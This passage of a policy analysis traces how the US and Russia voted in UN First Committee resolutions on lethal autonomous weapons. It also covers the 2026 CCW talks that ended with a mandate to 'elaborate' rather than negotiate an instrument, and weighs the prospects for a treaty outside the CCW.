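The United States shares part of this objection. Its delegate said that operative paragraph 3 and preambular paragraph 7, on which there was no separate vote, do not reflect what states have agreed in the CCW. It called the New York consultations unhelpful, although it had voted for the resolution that convened them. It also objected to taking up the subject again in 2026, while the Geneva process was still under way and the outcome of that year's review conference was unknown.

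Waiting for one forum to finish before another takes up its work makes some sense. Treaty advocates would answer that the Assembly needs the subject on its agenda because the Geneva process might fail. Putting it on the agenda also does not commit any state to negotiations.

Russia and the United States both opposed the call for a treaty, the reference to negotiations and the agenda item, but they voted differently on each of the other eight paragraphs. The United States accepted that human rights law applies and that the weapons carry risks, while Russia supported none of the paragraphs. The United States cast the only vote against the paragraph on the New York consultations, and Russia abstained.

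### Is the American change about these weapons?

Washington's votes on other texts in 2025 suggest that much of its change had little to do with autonomous weapons.

The resolution on AI in the military domain is the closest comparison. In the 2024 plenary it passed 159-2-5, with Russia voting against. A year later five states voted no, including the United States, which had now joined Russia, Iran and Israel in asking for votes on the text. The US shift to opposition therefore extended to a text that proposed neither a treaty nor negotiations.

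The American vote against the resolution on AI in nuclear command systems is weaker evidence of a change, because the resolution was new in 2025 and there is no earlier vote to compare. France and the United Kingdom also asked for votes on it, and 44 states abstained in the plenary. Opposition to it may have more to do with how nuclear powers guard their arsenals than with the new administration.

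The clearest evidence comes from texts that have nothing to do with AI. The two lists that Reaching Critical Will compiled for 2024 and 2025 contain six resolutions that the committee adopted without a vote in the first year and put to a recorded vote in the second, after the United States asked for one. They concern:

- an arms race in outer space
- confidence-building in space
- disarmament and development
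- environmental norms in arms control
- the UN Disarmament Commission
- regional security in Central Africa

None of the six drew more than three no votes in the committee.

The United States cast the only vote against the committee's text on the Disarmament Commission, a UN forum for discussing disarmament, which passed 168-1-0. The American delegate said it was inefficient to meet for three weeks every year for 26 years and reach agreement only twice. The United States also cast the only committee votes against two paragraphs of the resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty. It moved from abstaining to voting no on the cluster munitions resolution because the text criticised states for leaving the cluster munitions treaty.

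Two complaints recur in these explanations: that UN meetings cost money and achieve little, and that resolutions intrude on decisions that belong to each state. The first closely resembles the American case against more work on autonomous weapons in New York. The objection to operative paragraph 3 is more specific, because it concerns what states have agreed in the CCW. In the same statement, the United States said that it strongly supports the expert group. It opposed the Assembly having a role in the process, but not discussion of the weapons or a future instrument that the CCW parties agree on by consensus.

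## What the votes led to in New York and Geneva

The majority's main gain in New York was a two-day meeting. On 12 and 13 May 2025, 96 states took part in the informal consultations the Assembly had set up in resolution 79/62. International organisations, campaigners, academics and companies also attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*. Guterres and Spoljaric opened the meeting with recorded statements repeating their call for a treaty by 2026, and panels of experts took up much of the two days.

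Every UN member could attend, but only about half (96) did. The total does not show how many of them were not parties to the CCW.

The panels concentrated on human rights law, international criminal law, ethics and security, which the Geneva talks had treated lightly. Many delegations, particularly from the Global South, feared that the weapons would spread quickly, including to armed groups, and make it easier to start a war. Many also supported the two-tier approach.

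States disagreed about whether New York should have any role. Campaigners wanted the meeting to lead to treaty negotiations. Russia and the United States later dismissed the meeting as repetitive or unhelpful. The Dutch ambassador, who chaired the expert group, read out the Geneva mandate and called it "a carefully crafted formula", according to the Government of the Netherlands.

The Assembly had asked states only to exchange views, so the consultations could not have produced a mandate, and going further required another resolution. Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet again in New York and to adopt a text aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly instead encouraged "further exchanges" and did not schedule a second round.

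### From 42 states to 76

In Geneva, more states were asking for negotiations. On 5 September 2025 Brazil told the expert group that 42 states, including itself, were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the chair's draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes the statement as a highlight of a week of technical debate, much of it about how to characterise the weapons and what human control over them means.

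Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists 39 CCW parties and three observers (Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand) as signatories. Sixteen of the 42 are NATO members, including France, Germany and Italy. Two months later, Belgium was the only NATO member to sponsor the Assembly's resolution. The NATO signatories may prefer the CCW as a forum. But calling for negotiations there also commits them to little, since the talks could not begin without American consent.

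Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted the states that support elements work in the CCW expert group in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). There were 46 by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, when the African Group spoke in favour, and four more joined at the group's last session, which began on 31 August, bringing the total to 76. Seventy of these states are CCW parties, a majority of the 128 parties and up from the 66 that Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted in August.

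Not all of the 76 states asked for a treaty. Some had never explicitly supported a legally binding instrument, although Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that support one in general. The 76 also endorsed versions of the draft from before the final week's changes.

Opponents of a treaty are also more prominent in the Geneva talks than in the Assembly's votes. Automated Decision Research recorded contributions from 49 countries at the March 2026 session, with Russia speaking most often. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

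### The text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its elements by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the adoption took place on Friday 4 September (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the date as Saturday 5 September, so the session probably ran past midnight.

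According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the resulting elements describe a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention and can cause death. They exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack decides the specific target and timing. The group had already provisionally agreed on much of this description in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), on the understanding that no part was final until every part was agreed.

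The elements call on states to:

- keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command
- limit the types of target, the scale and duration of operations, and the area they cover
- make it possible to switch the weapons off where feasible
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily

They also affirm that responsibility for using a weapon can't pass to a machine.

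Treaty advocates care as much about what the group left out. The ICRC complained that the experts had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition or restriction and had only restated general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was dropped from the final text. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. It still called the agreed elements a solid basis and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

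Russia drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. It welcomed the consensus, saw no convincing case for new prohibitions, and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions. The United Kingdom asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but did not call for a mandate to negotiate.

China also welcomed the report. In New York it had wanted a definition before any negotiations. By September states had agreed on a characterisation that covered only lethal systems, as China had wanted. China abstained again the next month when the First Committee voted on a call for negotiations. It may have had other objections to the draft, but the lack of an agreed definition explains its position less well than it did in 2025.

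### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

That call went further than resolution 80/57. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to ask the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Even this text did not specify that the instrument should be binding.

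Rival plans for the group's next mandate were already circulating. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, suggested allowing two years.

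The United States wanted a non-binding document. It argued that states could put such a document into practice without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice change, according to 日本時事新聞. In its paper, the United States also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.

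| Plan | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted in November 2026 | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

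The review conference opened on 16 November and went badly from the first day. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week.

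Support for a treaty was nevertheless broad. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that nearly a hundred governments were in favour.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. By Thursday evening delegations had put the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the majority began to make concessions. The proposed "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with both binding and non-binding elements.

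At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30. The head of the Russian delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that allowed negotiations of any kind.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and the decisive meeting took place behind closed doors. But a Straits Times report from that Friday, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), supports part of the account. It too describes Russia as stalling and negotiators as considering a non-binding deal.

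The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The group is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. It will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its report to the 2028 meeting of the parties, the group must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session starts on 1 March 2027.

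The group may now write the instrument itself, whereas its previous mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of one, according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. Its 2028 deadline is the one Schialer proposed, three years before the final report in the American plan. The conference also formally endorsed the September elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

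The campaigners' disappointment is understandable, though, because the 163 governments had asked for negotiations three weeks earlier and the parties did not agree to any. The group also has to adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so Russia could block a recommendation for a protocol as it blocked the word "negotiate".

### Did the same states resist?

Russia and the United States, the two governments that observers blame for the outcome in Geneva, both voted no in New York in October. The votes were therefore a good guide to where resistance would come from, but a less useful guide to who would use a veto. Belarus and Israel also voted no and, as CCW parties, could have blocked a decision, but Løvold, Deen and the Associated Press do not describe either as doing so. North Korea, which also voted no, is not a party to the convention and had no veto.

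Even Russia and the United States seem to have played different roles. Løvold blames both in the headline and describes both weakening the text earlier in the week, but reports that only Russia refused the word "negotiate" in the last hours. The United States stated in its own paper that it preferred a non-binding document, but it had no need to object once Russia had refused.

The same could be true of states with quieter doubts. Under consensus, one open objection is enough to block negotiations, so other governments that would rather not negotiate can stay silent, including some that voted yes in New York. The conference's final document names no objectors, so it doesn't show how many such governments there were.

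### A treaty among the willing

The CCW does not prevent its parties from negotiating a treaty elsewhere. States negotiated one outside the CCW on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and another on nuclear weapons through the General Assembly.

The cluster munitions treaty began with a similar failure. In November 2006 a CCW review conference could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway invited willing states to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 governments committed there to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted one in Dublin.

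The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join the treaty. Britain, France and Germany joined even though they had stockpiles to destroy. They could do so partly because the treaty lets its members fight alongside allies that have not joined.

The conference the Assembly convened adopted the nuclear weapons ban in July 2017, with 122 states voting for it. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. The difference between the nuclear and cluster bomb cases has more to do with the weapons than with the forum, since NATO's strategy relies on nuclear arms in a way it never relied on cluster bombs.

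An autonomous weapons treaty would be most likely to follow the cluster munitions example if the European states among the 42 were willing to negotiate outside the CCW, but so far they have offered to negotiate only within it. Either choice of forum would also lose some states' support. Egypt and Pakistan object to treaties that states conclude outside the UN, while Britain and the 14 states that joined its 2025 statement want any negotiations to stay in the CCW.

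The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. Rauf expects the launch of a separate process to depend on what the CCW achieves by then and on whether the treaty's supporters are willing to act. Løvold thinks they should act now.

### What a treaty without the major powers could do

Supporters argue that a treaty can influence governments that never join it, and there is some evidence for this from the cluster munitions convention. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped producing them, citing falling orders and the political difficulty of getting exports approved. When the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, Britain, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also bind significant arms producers such as France, Germany and Sweden if they joined. It could restrict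 their exports, which would address the fear of proliferation that many states raised in New York.

The argument against a treaty is that the states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons would continue to do so. 日本時事新聞 argues that if Japan joined a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and its ally the United States, it would accept limits that its neighbours did not. China abstained in October, and the other three voted no. The Japanese government said in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that the states with advanced technology had to take part.

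The war in Ukraine supports this view. Russia and Ukraine, which have not joined the ban on cluster munitions, have both used them, and Lithuania has left the ban. Governments that feel threatened may not keep to a norm that their likely enemy ignores.

But a CCW protocol would also bind only the states that joined it. Consensus gives the major powers a say in the content, which makes them more likely to join, and sometimes this works. In 1995 the CCW parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in war, and the United States, Russia and China all joined that protocol. They had much less to give up then, because armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas several are investing heavily in autonomous weapons. If those powers keep refusing, the only realistic options are probably a treaty without them or no treaty.

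A norm against autonomous weapons would also be harder to police than either precedent. Inspectors can count cluster bombs and watch a government destroy them. Autonomy depends partly on software, so an update could turn a drone that needs a pilot into one that picks its own targets. After a strike, the wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target, so treaty members would often struggle to prove a violation by an outsider or by one of their own.
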